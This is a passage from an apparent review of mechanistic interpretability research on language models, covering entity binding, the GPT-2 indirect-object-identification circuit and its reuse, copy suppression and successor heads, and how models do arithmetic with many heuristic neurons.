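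Feng and Steinhardt found that the answers barely changed when they altered the apparent positions of the people or the countries. This is compatible with ordering IDs because they altered the positions after the model had assigned the labels. A label can record that a pair came second and stay attached to that pair when its apparent position changes.

### Three ways to find the same answer

With only two pairs, a model can answer by remembering that the question concerns the second one. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested whether this still works in longer lists. They used pairs of prompts like these:

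- "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"
- "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

They patched the activity at the end of the second prompt into the first, at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer. The new answer reveals what the activity contained:

| Mechanism | What the activity contains | Answer |
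|---|---|---|
| Positional | The question concerns the second group | jam |
| Lexical | The question concerns Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | pie |

In the reflexive result, the patch might simply have carried the word "pie". To check this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the answer in the second prompt to "cod", which does not occur in the first. The same patch did not make the model answer "cod", but patching one layer later, after retrieval, did. The activity at the earlier layer must therefore have been a pointer, which works only if the word it points to is in the text.

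With 20 groups in Gemma 2 2B, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone when it pointed to the first or last group. When it pointed to a middle group, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the other answers came from nearby groups, which suggests that the positional signal was approximate. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms were much more precise there.

The wording of the question determined which of the two mechanisms mattered more. The answer to "What does Tim love?" comes after "Tim" in the text, so the model can store the name alongside "tea" and find it there later. The answer to "Who loves tea?" comes before "tea". Attention cannot carry "tea" back to "Tim", so the model relies more on a pointer that "tea" has already received from "Tim".

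Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in a formula for the model's preference for group i:

score(i) = w × bell curve centred on the positional group + a bonus if i is the lexical group + a bonus if i is the reflexive group

They fitted the weight w, the bonuses and the width of the curve to the model's responses. The curve is narrow for groups near the ends and wide for those in the middle. On a scale where 1 means the predicted probabilities are identical to the model's, the formula scored 0.95 on new combinations. A version that always chose the positional group scored 0.44, and giving every group the same probability scored 0.50.

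The 0.44 score makes the positional account look weaker than it is, because that version always puts all its probability on one answer. With the bell curve alone, the score was between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which word the question asked for. The tests also make the mechanisms point to different answers, whereas in an ordinary prompt they all point to the same one. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional mechanism agree with one of the others, the model consistently gave the answer they agreed on. The 20% therefore measures which mechanism determines the answer when they disagree, not how often the model answers correctly.

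### More entities and different formats

The accounts of binding come from quite different conditions.

| Account | Size of the context | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Binding IDs (Feng and Steinhardt) | 2 or 3 pairs | Pythia and LLaMA, up to 30 billion parameters, and 65 billion on one task |
| Lookbacks (Prakash and colleagues) | 2 characters and 2 objects | 14, 70 and 405 billion |
| Mixed retrieval (Gur-Arieh and colleagues) | 3 to 20 groups | Nine models, 2 to 72 billion |

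Position alone describes behaviour well with two or three groups. In Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, its influence on the middle groups declined as Gur-Arieh and colleagues raised the number of groups from 3 to 20. Longer lists also make prompts longer, so they repeated the test with filler sentences that made all the prompts the same length. The pattern stayed much the same, which means that the number of groups mattered more than the length. But with 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal almost vanished for most of the first half of the list, and the lexical mechanism weakened too. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this may be why models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

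The decline plausibly occurs because the labels crowd together. Feng and Steinhardt found that when two pairs had very similar labels, a model could no longer tell them apart, and accuracy fell to about 50%. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that classifiers could easily identify the first and last groups from the model's activity but confused the middle ones, more so as the list grew.

The format of the task can change the mechanism even with two pairs. Feng and Steinhardt gave Tulu 13B, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, a list of options such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", followed by a film review to classify. They replaced the activity at the end of the word "Negative" and at the space after it with activity from a prompt in which the letters were exchanged. This almost completely reversed which letter the model gave. If the model had been using binding IDs, the replacement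 should have had no effect, because the word and its place in the list were the same in both prompts. The model had apparently stored the letter directly with the option, without a shared label.

A researcher who explained binding from two-pair prompts alone would therefore make wrong predictions about long lists and some multiple-choice questions. But the number of mechanisms does not grow with the number of tasks. The positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms recurred across ten tasks in two models, and across all nine models on the two tasks that Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested on every model. This resembles the earlier example in which each shared head had four functions. The leverage argument still holds, though studying general mechanisms saves less work, provided that researchers vary the number of entities and the format before they treat a mechanism as general.

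These explanations are also difficult to compare with task circuits because they mostly describe what information is present at each token and layer, not which heads move it. Feng and Steinhardt only speculate that certain heads compare the labels. If two tasks used the same binding procedure through different heads, their circuits could show little overlap.

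## Indirect object identification: one task circuit, reused and disputed

Accounts of binding mostly describe what information a model holds at each token. For one narrow task, indirect object identification, researchers have also worked out which attention heads move the information. The model must complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the park, John gave a ball to" with the indirect object, "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced the circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small. One team later found that a task about colours uses most of the same kinds of heads. Another found that indirect object identification has many circuits with few connections in common.

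### How the circuit picks a name

GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads. Across 100,000 sentences, it assigned a higher probability to the right name than to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average, and a difference of that size makes a name about 35 times as probable.

Wang and colleagues describe the procedure as finding the names, ruling out any that occurs twice, and giving the one that remains. Three groups of heads do most of this:

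1. Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write a record of its position.
2. Inhibition heads act at the final "to". They attend to the second "John", pick up the record and write a signal that steers later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads also act at "to". Without the signal they would attend to both names, but with it they attend mostly to "Mary" and raise that name's logit.

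Induction heads also help to detect the repetition. At the second "John" they attend to "went", the word that followed the first "John", as usual. But the inhibition heads use the result as a sign that "John" has occurred before, and where, rather than as a prediction that "went" comes next. A researcher who knew induction heads only from repeated text would recognise their attention pattern here but misjudge their purpose.

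The inhibition signal contains both the repeated name and its position. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in the inhibition heads' output from altered sentences. The right name's lead over the wrong one was roughly:

lead = 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

Each signal is 1 when it correctly points to "John" and −1 when it points to "Mary", and the name signal is 0 when it points to an unrelated name. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The position signal has a larger effect than the name signal.

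### Size and tests

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. Besides the groups above, it includes two previous-token heads that the induction heads rely on, two heads that lower the correct name's logit, and eight backups for the name movers. Each head matters only at certain tokens, so the circuit covers 1.1% of all head and token position pairs.

Wang and colleagues found the heads with path patching, a version of activation patching that changes a head's output only along chosen routes to a later component. This separates a head's direct effect from its effect through other heads. The team started from the logits and worked backwards, patching in activations from sentences with three unrelated names.

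To test the circuit, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over such three-name sentences, built from the same template. These averages don't indicate which name occurred twice. Setting the outputs to zero had given noisy results. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's lead for the right name. Miller and colleagues later found that this faithfulness score depends heavily on the ablation method.

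A version with half the heads was about as faithful, even though it left out the backup heads and those that lower the right name's logit. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should do similar damage. The damage was similar when they removed random heads or whole groups. But when they searched for the removals that caused the largest mismatch, the gap reached 3.09, almost as large as the model's original lead.

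The circuit also leaves out the MLP blocks, which Wang and colleagues let run as normal. The model could still do the task after losing any one MLP block other than the first, but not after losing all the later blocks together. The circuit therefore describes how attention heads route names, but does not fully explain how the model does the task.

### Changing the prompts

All the sentences came from 15 templates in which only one name is repeated. Wang and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the model would make more errors when both names were repeated, and tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt. GPT-2 Small then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original prompts. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not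 cause the errors.

This is a successful prediction, although Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit. The three steps describe the original templates well, but the model also has some other way to tell the names apart. If it only ruled out repeated names, it would rule out both names in these prompts and should be right about half the time. GPT-2 Small was right 77% of the time. The inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", a pattern that never arises in the original templates and that the analysis does not cover.

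### The same kinds of heads on a task about colours

Merullo and colleagues looked for the circuit in GPT-2 Medium because GPT-2 Small was poor at the second task they wanted to study. They found all the groups of heads that Wang and colleagues had described. One difference involved a head that lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. In the larger model, this head attends to the repeated name, which helps the model choose the other name.

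In the second task, Colored Objects, each prompt gives a solved example, then lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one. For example, it might mention a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then ask what colour the pencil is. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours, but picked the right one only 49.6% of the time.

Much as they do with names, duplicate-token and induction heads first detect that "pencil" has occurred twice. A different group, which Merullo and colleagues call content-gatherer heads, then carries information about the pencil to the end of the prompt, and mover heads use it to choose a colour to copy. When the researchers stopped the content-gatherer heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, close to chance among three colours. Doing the same to random heads in those layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

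The repetition marks what the mover heads should avoid attending to in the name task and what they should attend to in the colour task. This accounts for nearly all the difference between the circuits. Of the 32 most important heads across the two tasks, 25 (78%) are important in both. The name task adds three inhibition heads and the head that lowers logits, and the colour task adds three content-gatherer heads.

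The two tasks shared fewer individual heads in larger models. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the strongest direct effect on the output in each task. The tasks had five of these heads in common in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet in GPT-2 XL, four of the name task's ten heads also acted as mover heads on the colour task, and one lowered logits in both tasks. A larger model has more heads that can do the same job, so two tasks may use the same method even if they share few heads.

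### Repairing the colour task

The strongest evidence that the two tasks share a mechanism comes from an attempt to correct the model's mistakes. The three inhibition heads were active on the colour task, but they spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the solved example. The head that lowers logits mostly attended to the first token, the usual attention sink. If these heads could work as they do in the name task, making them attend to the wrong colours should reduce the model's mistakes.

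Merullo and colleagues therefore forced each head, at the final token, to divide its attention equally between the two wrong colours.

| Heads adjusted | Accuracy on colours |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| The head that lowers logits | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The intervention caused no new mistakes. But the researchers used their knowledge of which colours were wrong to direct the heads' attention, so the 93.7% accuracy does not measure what the model could do alone. One of the heads lowers the logits of whatever it attends to, so the gain from directing it to the wrong colours is especially unsurprising.

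The inhibition heads are more informative because they work mainly through other heads. After the researchers adjusted the inhibition heads, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours and as much or more to the right one. The mover heads' direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled on average, and the heads that had contributed most beforehand tended to gain most, with a rank correlation of 0.69. Wang and colleagues' account of the name task predicts this chain of effects, which the researchers could not have established from a list of shared heads.

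Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model fails to do this unaided because the information about which object the question concerns arrives too late for the inhibition heads to use. The content-gatherer heads, which supply that information, are in layers 11 to 13, and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13.

### A task that works differently

The colour task and the name task both require the model to copy one of several words from the prompt. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied a task where the answer isn't in the prompt. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", a model should continue with a number above 32. GPT-2 Small gave such numbers an average of 81.7 percentage points more probability than lower ones.

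A few attention heads carry the "32" to the end of the sentence, where the last four MLP blocks raise the logits of years after 32. No single neuron can make the comparison, because each one promotes a fixed pattern of years more or less strongly, but the summed outputs of the ten most important neurons in one block approximate it. When only the circuit received the real start year and the rest of the model received "01", the model kept 89.5% of its original performance.

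In GPT-2 Small, two of the seven heads that Hanna and colleagues list in the greater-than circuit are also induction heads in Wang and colleagues' name circuit, so Merullo and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say the two circuits have essentially no overlap. In GPT-2 Medium, Merullo and colleagues found that 3 of the 18 components in the greater-than circuit also belong to the name circuit, all of them induction heads. The two tasks share a way of finding earlier tokens, but the greater-than comparison takes place in MLP blocks, which the study of the name circuit largely ignored.

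The model also uses the greater-than circuit on other prompts, sometimes when it shouldn't. On its own, the circuit kept 98.8% of performance when the sentence gave the years in which something started and ended, and 88.9% on a range of prices. On an increasing list of years it kept 67.8%, or 90.3% after the researchers added another MLP block and two heads. But "ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17" activated the same circuit, and the model predicted years after 1732 where the answer should be an earlier year. On "1732 is smaller than 17", where the circuit would have helped, the model didn't use it and repeated "32". Whether the model uses the circuit seems to depend more on the form of the prompt than on whether the answer requires a larger number.

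### Many circuits for the same task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, question whether a task has a single circuit at all. They treat a circuit as a set of edges, the connections between components, and search for a small set that can do the name task in GPT-2 Small. After finding one, they search again with a penalty for using the same edges:

cost = errors + a × edges kept + b × how well the discarded edges do the task + c × kept edges that an earlier circuit also uses

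The constants a, b and c determine how much each term matters. The search selects which edges to keep without changing the model's weights. It found one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. Both produced the right name every time, and the edges left out of either one did no better than guessing. The circuits shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 edges that appear in at least one of them. Two random sets of edges of those sizes would share about 46.

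The penalty explains only part of the difference. When Chen and colleagues left it out and changed only the random starting values of the search, two circuits shared 18.5% of their edges. Across 20 searches with the penalty, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit. Results were similar for eight other tasks in GPT-2 Small and for Pythia-160M, although Pythia-160M's circuits were less accurate.

The circuits overlap more in their nodes, which are mostly attention heads and MLP blocks, than in their edges. Two circuits that shared 4.1% of their edges shared 64.2% of their nodes. But each contained around 70% of all the nodes, so even two random selections of that size would share more than half. These circuits are spread over much more of the model than Wang and colleagues' 26 heads.

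Chen and colleagues distinguish this from backup heads, which take over only after an ablation. They argue that several circuits are already active in the intact model. They also offer a proof that such alternatives exist under certain conditions. A large model has so many possible sets of edges that some very different sets must have nearly the same total effect on the output. However, the proof assumes that the effects of edges simply add up, which is hard to justify when the researchers have removed 96% of the edges.

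### What happens when everything else is zero

Chen and colleagues ran their circuits with every edge outside the circuit set to zero, the method that Wang and colleagues had rejected as noisy. This is a demanding test of whether a circuit can work alone, but its components may behave differently in the full model.

The smallest circuit gives the right answer by a method that the intact model probably doesn't use. It has three edges, which run from the input to the first MLP block, then to head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output. It picks the right name 86.7% of the time, yet Wang and colleagues found that in the full model this head attends mainly to the right name and lowers its logit. The circuit probably succeeds because zeroing the other edges removes the inputs to the head's query-key calculation. The head would then attend equally to every token and lower the logit of "John", which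 occurs twice, more than that of "Mary", which occurs once.

But zeroing cannot explain all the variation. Chen and colleagues also tested ACDC, an automated method that removes edges one at a time, and changed only the order in which it examined heads within a layer. When ACDC replaced the activity on removed edges with activity from another prompt, 174 edges appeared in every run, about half of an average circuit. When it used zeros instead, 302 edges appeared in every run, about a seventh of an average circuit.

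Edge Pruning, another search method, also replaces removed edges with activity from other prompts. The least similar pair of its circuits shared 34% of their edges when the circuits had to reproduce the full model's probabilities for every token, but only 6.4% when they just had to get the name right. Many different circuits can choose between two names, but fewer can also reproduce the rest of the model's predictions.

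Chen and colleagues regard the circuits as real and causally relevant, but each as one of many that can do the task. On this view, Wang and colleagues found a circuit for the name task, but a faithfulness score is not enough to show that it is the only one. The existence of many circuits also complicates comparisons between tasks. If two searches on the same task give circuits that share 18.5% of their edges, low overlap between the circuits for two different tasks may be due to the search as much as to the tasks.

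### Whether the repair survives

This objection applies to the 78% overlap, which depends on how Merullo and colleagues selected the heads and where they set the threshold. With another method, they might have found that the name and colour tasks share more or fewer heads.

The repair experiment is much less vulnerable to these objections because it did not need to assume that the circuit was unique or could work alone. Merullo and colleagues changed the attention of four heads and left the rest of GPT-2 Medium running. As they predicted, the inhibition heads turned the mover heads away from the wrong colours. That result would hold even if other circuits can also choose a colour.

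Merullo and colleagues took the inhibition heads from the name task and tested them on colours, which is better evidence of reuse than searching again and finding a similar-looking group. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, distinguish between testing the same heads on new inputs and selecting heads again for each task.

Li and colleagues also point out that intervening inside the full model does not prove that the chosen heads are enough to do the task. This limit also applies to the repair. The inhibition heads can steer the mover heads in both tasks, but this is useful only in the name task. On unmodified colour prompts, the inhibition heads slightly reduced the right answer's lead. The experiment therefore supports a reusable mechanism for choosing among words in the prompt, but not the claim that GPT-2 Medium normally solves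 both tasks with the same complete circuit.

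## Copy suppression and successor heads: general parts found through narrow tasks

Two of the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' name circuit lower the logit of the correct name. Olsson and colleagues had seen similar heads in larger models. Some heads there find the earlier copy of a repeated passage, as an induction head does, but then lower the logit of the token that came next. It is odd that training leaves a model with parts that work against the right answer. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) use the term "negative heads" for attention heads like these, which mainly reduce the model's confidence in particular tokens. They took one from the name circuit, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small (L10H7), and studied what it does on ordinary web text.

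### How copy suppression works

McDougall and colleagues explain the head's behaviour in three steps, using the prompt "All's fair in love and":

1. Earlier layers predict that the next word is "love", which is already in the text.
2. At "and", L10H7 detects this prediction and attends back to "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which makes other words more probable, including "war".

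The same steps produce L10H7's apparent mistake on the name task. The name movers in layer 9 predict "Mary", which is already in the sentence, so L10H7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit, though not by enough to change the answer. On repeated random tokens, L10H7 lowers the logit of the token that the induction heads predict. No other head in GPT-2 Small scored as high on either test.

To see how typical this was, McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of web-text predictions that the head affected most. These predictions accounted for half of its benefit to the model. In 80% of the sample, a token from the text was among the model's ten most likely predictions before L10H7 acted, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten whose logits it lowered most. For example, after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the head lowered the logit for "Adobe",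 which made "passwords" more likely. The head reduces loss on average, but it worsens almost as many predictions as it improves.

### Evidence from the weights

A head's weights are the same on every input, so a calculation from the weights can cover the whole vocabulary. McDougall and colleagues represented each token by the first MLP block's output for it when no other token contributes.

The researchers first assumed that L10H7 attends to a single token and calculated its effect on every logit. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the attended token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "their". On real text, when the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.2% of cases.

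They then tested which tokens the head attends to. As the query, they used the direction in the residual stream that corresponds to predicting a given token, and they compared it with the keys of all tokens. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the best match was the predicted token itself. The match was much weaker when the query represented the current token instead of a prediction, so the head responds mainly to tokens the model is predicting. This second test was needed because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score possible next tokens, so the head might have been matching similar vectors.

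### What the 76.9% measures

McDougall and colleagues next removed everything L10H7 does except copy suppression. At each position, they kept only what the head takes from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicts there, and only the part of it that lowers those tokens' own logits. They compared this with replacing the head's entire direct contribution with its average:

effect explained = 1 − (average change when only copy suppression remains) / (average change when the whole head is averaged out)

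The change is the KL divergence from the model's normal predictions, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. With invented numbers, if averaging out the whole head changes the predictions by 0.100 and keeping only copy suppression changes them by 0.023, then copy suppression explains 77% of the head's effect. The measured value was 76.9%, rising to 88.1% for the 1% of predictions on which the head mattered most. These are shares of one head's direct effect, not of the model's total loss.

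Copy suppression accounted for 82% of L10H7's average effect on the loss, but only 45% when the researchers counted just the size of each change, so that helpful and harmful changes could not cancel out. L10H7 scored higher than any other head, but the ablation also preserved more than half of the effect of many others, so a score of 50% would be weak evidence that a head does copy suppression.

A more important limit is that the ablation uses the head's actual attention weights, so it tests what the head does with the tokens it attends to, but not whether copy suppression explains how strongly it attends to them. When McDougall and colleagues recalculated the attention using only the predictions in the residual stream, the share of the head's effect they could explain fell to 25%. It rose to 61% after they allowed for related words, such as "prison" when the text contains "prisons", and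 fitted two extra numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Most of the worst remaining errors involved capitalised words, which the head still seemed to suppress. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot say exactly when the head acts or how strongly.

### Self-repair

Self-repair occurs when researchers disable one part of a model and later parts make up for some of the loss, as backup heads do. Copy suppression also causes self-repair, though no head takes over another's job. If researchers ablate the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly by layer 10. L10H7 then has less to suppress, so it lowers the logit of "Mary" less.

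McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later part contributes to the right name's lead before and after they ablate the three main name movers:

share of self-repair = (contribution after − contribution before) / the sum of this difference over all later parts

A head that contributes −2 before and −0.5 after therefore adds 1.5 to the repair. The two negative heads in the name circuit accounted for 39% of the repair. When the researchers replaced only the signal from the name movers to these two heads, the heads attended almost equally to both names, which supports the explanation.

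Backup heads react in the opposite way, attending less to a name when a name mover predicts it and more when the name mover is gone. Removing the predicted name from the name movers' signal barely changed most backup heads, so some other information in that signal must control them. Copy suppression therefore explains only part of self-repair, even on this one task. But, like backup heads, it can hide part of a name mover's importance in an ablation experiment.

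### Why models develop negative heads

McDougall and colleagues offer three speculative theories of why negative heads form. The first is that training penalizes overconfidence. L10H7 spreads predictions out, whereas most heads concentrate them. It does this by lowering the logits of particular tokens, while an entropy neuron shrinks the gaps between all logits. The second is that negative heads correct naive copying. A word that has appeared once is more likely to appear again, so early heads may learn to repeat words too readily. The third is that negative heads counter a tendency to repeat the current token, which GPT-2 may have because it uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. But Pythia models use separate matrices and still show copy suppression, though it is weaker, so this cannot be the whole reason.

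If negative heads correct naive copying, copying should develop first or at about the same time. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, followed Pythia models through training on the name task. The 160-million-parameter model passed through a period when it preferred the wrong name. At step 2,000, it gave the right name the higher logit on only 31.7% of prompts, although its predictions of ordinary text were still improving. A group of heads was copying the repeated name. The head that contributes most to suppressing that name in the finished model was barely active:

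| Training step | Attention to the repeated name | Direct effect on that name's logit |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.9% | −0.03 |
| 3,000 | 84.9% | −1.34 |
| 143,000 | 93.4% | −6.22 |

Dahiya and Blondin then gave this one head its final weights while leaving the rest of the step-2,000 model unchanged. The right name's average lead rose from −0.75 to 0.85, closing about 35% of the gap to its final value. The same change closed 68% of the gap in the 410-million-parameter model and 41% in the 1-billion-parameter model.

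This order fits the theory about naive copying. However, Dahiya and Blondin do not explain why copying develops first, and they chose the suppressing heads for their effect on the name task, so these heads may not do copy suppression on other text. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), small models trained to sort lists also developed a copying head and a copy-suppressing head. The two heads work in parallel, so the suppressing head cannot read the copying head's output and react to its errors the way L10H7 reacts to the name movers.

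### Successor heads

Successor heads turn an item in an ordered series into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "3" into "4". *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong et al., 2023) reports them in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. As with L10H7, the main evidence comes from the weights. If a head attends to "3" and its output-value calculation raises the score for "4" more than for any other item in the series, it has incremented the number.

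Gould and colleagues also examined how the heads represent position in a series and found what they call mod 10 features, each shared by numbers with the same last digit, such as 3, 13 and 23. Exchanging one feature for another can change the head's output. For example, replacing the feature for 3 with the one for 5 should make the head produce 6 instead of 4. The features also work for some series not written in digits, but not for days of the week or letters of the alphabet. The heads can increment days and letters too, so the features explain only part of what the heads do.

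Gould and colleagues found that a successor head performed several tasks on natural text from the Pile, a collection used to train Pythia. It continued numbered lists, including all 64 that they used as test prompts. It also helped to complete acronyms, copy earlier tokens and predict numbers greater than an earlier one.

Ameisen and Batson (2024), in *Circuits Updates*, informally repeated the search in an 18-layer model. For about 80% of the ordered tokens they tested, the best head raised the successor more than any other ordered token. Given "1", it also raised "two", "second" and "February", though less. Weights alone can't show whether the model uses a head, so they ablated each head on ordered sequences such as "1 2 3 4 5". The three heads with the best weights ranked first, third and fifth by how much ablating them affected the right answer. Two heads in earlier layers also had large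 effects without incrementing anything, perhaps by helping the successor heads. Ameisen and Batson did not test whether the model uses successor heads in prose such as "The next day, Tuesday".

### From the narrow task to the general account

The name task led McDougall and colleagues to L10H7 because the head's effect is easy to see there. But the task also led Wang and colleagues to call such heads "negative name movers", which is the wrong description because L10H7 suppresses nearly any word that the model is about to repeat. The head's benefit to the model also cannot be seen in this task. The right answer in every prompt is a name already in the sentence, so a head that discourages copying can only look harmful when the model is already predicting that name. The benefit can be seen on text where the predicted repetition is wrong.

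Whether copy suppression hurts performance on the name task depends on what earlier layers predict. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues found in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) that copy suppression heads help Pythia models with the task. Earlier layers strongly predict both names, and the heads weaken the prediction of the more frequent name, which is the wrong answer. This resembles what Merullo and colleagues found in GPT-2 Medium. A circuit search that keeps only parts that favour the right answer would therefore include these heads in Pythia but omit L10H7 in GPT-2 Small, even though they do the same thing.

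*Talking Heads* (2024) reports that the inhibition heads from the name circuit are also active on ordinary text when the model is about to continue a list. After "serotonin, dopamine, and", they attend to the items already named, which probably keeps the model from repeating them.

Ordinary text showed that successor heads have several functions, although a head identified only from numbers and days would seem to have one. This is the opposite of the mistake with L10H7, which seemed to have an unusual function on names but turned out to have the same main function everywhere. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate such functions by training a substitute for each attention layer. In Pythia-160M, the substitute replaces a layer's 12 heads with about 6,000 simpler units, only 64 of which are active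 at each token. They found separate units for incrementing numbers, completing abbreviations and suppressing copies, but these examples come from different layers, so they do not show that the method split one successor head into its several functions. About a quarter of the units corresponded to work spread over more than one original head, so even a complete description of one head can miss part of a mechanism.

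### Evidence from other models

Both types of head appear in Pythia models of different sizes, but which heads play these roles can change during training. Tigges and colleagues found that in the 160-million-parameter model, the main successor head lost this behaviour late in training, just as another head six layers deeper acquired more of it. An explanation of what successor heads do would still be correct after this change, although a list of the model's heads and their functions would be out of date.

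*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) reports a less favourable result for successor heads in three models with about 1 billion active parameters. In the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE, removing the top five candidate heads lowered accuracy on ordered sequences by only 1.7 percentage points, while removing eight previous-token heads lowered it by 57.6. But Xu selected the candidates by whether they attend to the current token, not by whether their weights increment it, and the top candidate in Pythia 1B gave 91% of its attention to the previous token. The result shows that this attention pattern is a poor way to find successor heads, but it doesn't show that OLMoE lacks them.

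Suppression is also less concentrated in some settings than in L10H7. When a model lists several answers to a factual question, attention in later layers lowers the logits of answers it has already given. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) found that most heads contribute moderately to both this suppression and the promotion of new answers. In Google's Gemma 3 12B, *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) identified five heads that help suppress the original answer when a question is negated. Replacing their outputs with those from the version without the negation shifted the gap between the original and alternative answers by 21.4% on a normalised scale, compared with 2.1% for random heads. Like L10H7, these heads suppress a particular answer, but the experiment does not show whether they respond to a prediction made by earlier layers.

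## Arithmetic: many small rules or one method?

GPT-2 Small performs greater-than comparison by summing the outputs of many neurons. Addition and subtraction are harder because only one answer is right. A model could have memorised the answers, learned a general procedure such as column addition, or combined many rough rules. A general procedure might take a page to explain, but if the circuit turned out to be thousands of separate rules, researchers would learn little for the effort of finding it.

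### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that language models do arithmetic with many rough rules rather than one method. They studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J on prompts such as "226 - 68 =", using all four basic operators and operands from 0 to 300. Every number, including the answer, was a single token. They kept only problems that the model solved, and found the circuit by patching in activations from unrelated problems, such as "21 + 17 =".

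In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads carry the two numbers and the operator to the equals sign, where MLP blocks in the second half of the model produce the answer. Faithfulness was 0.96 with everything outside this circuit set to its average over arithmetic problems. Keeping only the 200 most important neurons in each of the later MLP blocks, or about 1.5% of each block, still gave high faithfulness. Across the 16 blocks, that is 3,200 neurons for each operator's circuit. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 in total for subject-verb agreement in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, though they used a different selection method.

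Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of numbers and saw simple patterns. Some neurons fired when one of the numbers, or the answer, fell within a range. Others responded to a remainder, to particular digits, or to two equal numbers. A program then compared each neuron with a long list of such rules, and counted a match if the rule covered at least 60% of the problems that most strongly activated the neuron. By this standard, 91% of the top neurons followed at least one rule. The standard is lenient, so many of these neurons also fire on problems that their rule does not cover.

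For "226 - 68 =", one neuron in layer 24 fires because the answer is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. By itself, it cannot single out 158. The table adds three rules of the kinds Nikankin and colleagues found, with invented contributions to the logits of four candidate answers.

| Rule about the answer | 158 | 168 | 148 | 157 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
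| Even | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Remainder 3 when divided by 5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Remainder 2 when divided by 3 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Only 158 satisfies all four rules. Its lead over 168 is small, but if ten neurons implemented each rule, the lead would be 5 logits and 158 would be about 150 times as probable as 168.

Ablation supports this account. On problems to which a rule applied, removing all of its neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy fell less on other problems. It survived in part because other rules still favoured the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues also removed neurons from several rules that applied to the same problem, which lowered accuracy much more than removing as many neurons from rules that did not apply. In Pythia, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy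 close to zero. This effect was present from the earliest training snapshot with good arithmetic, so the researchers found no evidence that the rules had replaced an earlier method.

It is less clear why the rules sometimes fail. On average, Llama 3 8B had more relevant neurons for the problems it got wrong than for those it got right. Together, those neurons raised the right answer's logit less on the problems the model got wrong, but the difference was small and based on 50 problems of each kind.

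### How much the four operators share

Nikankin and colleagues report that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operator are unique to it, and therefore treat the operators as having four separate circuits. This understates the sharing. The figure seems to come from an overlap of 54% between pairs of operators, measured as the neurons in both circuits divided by the neurons in either one. For two circuits of equal size n with s neurons in common:

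overlap = s / (2n − s)

An overlap of 0.54 makes s about 0.70n, so two operators share about 70% of their neurons on average. At most about 30% of an operator's neurons can then be absent from all three other circuits. If the neurons were selected at random, two operators would share only about 1.5%.

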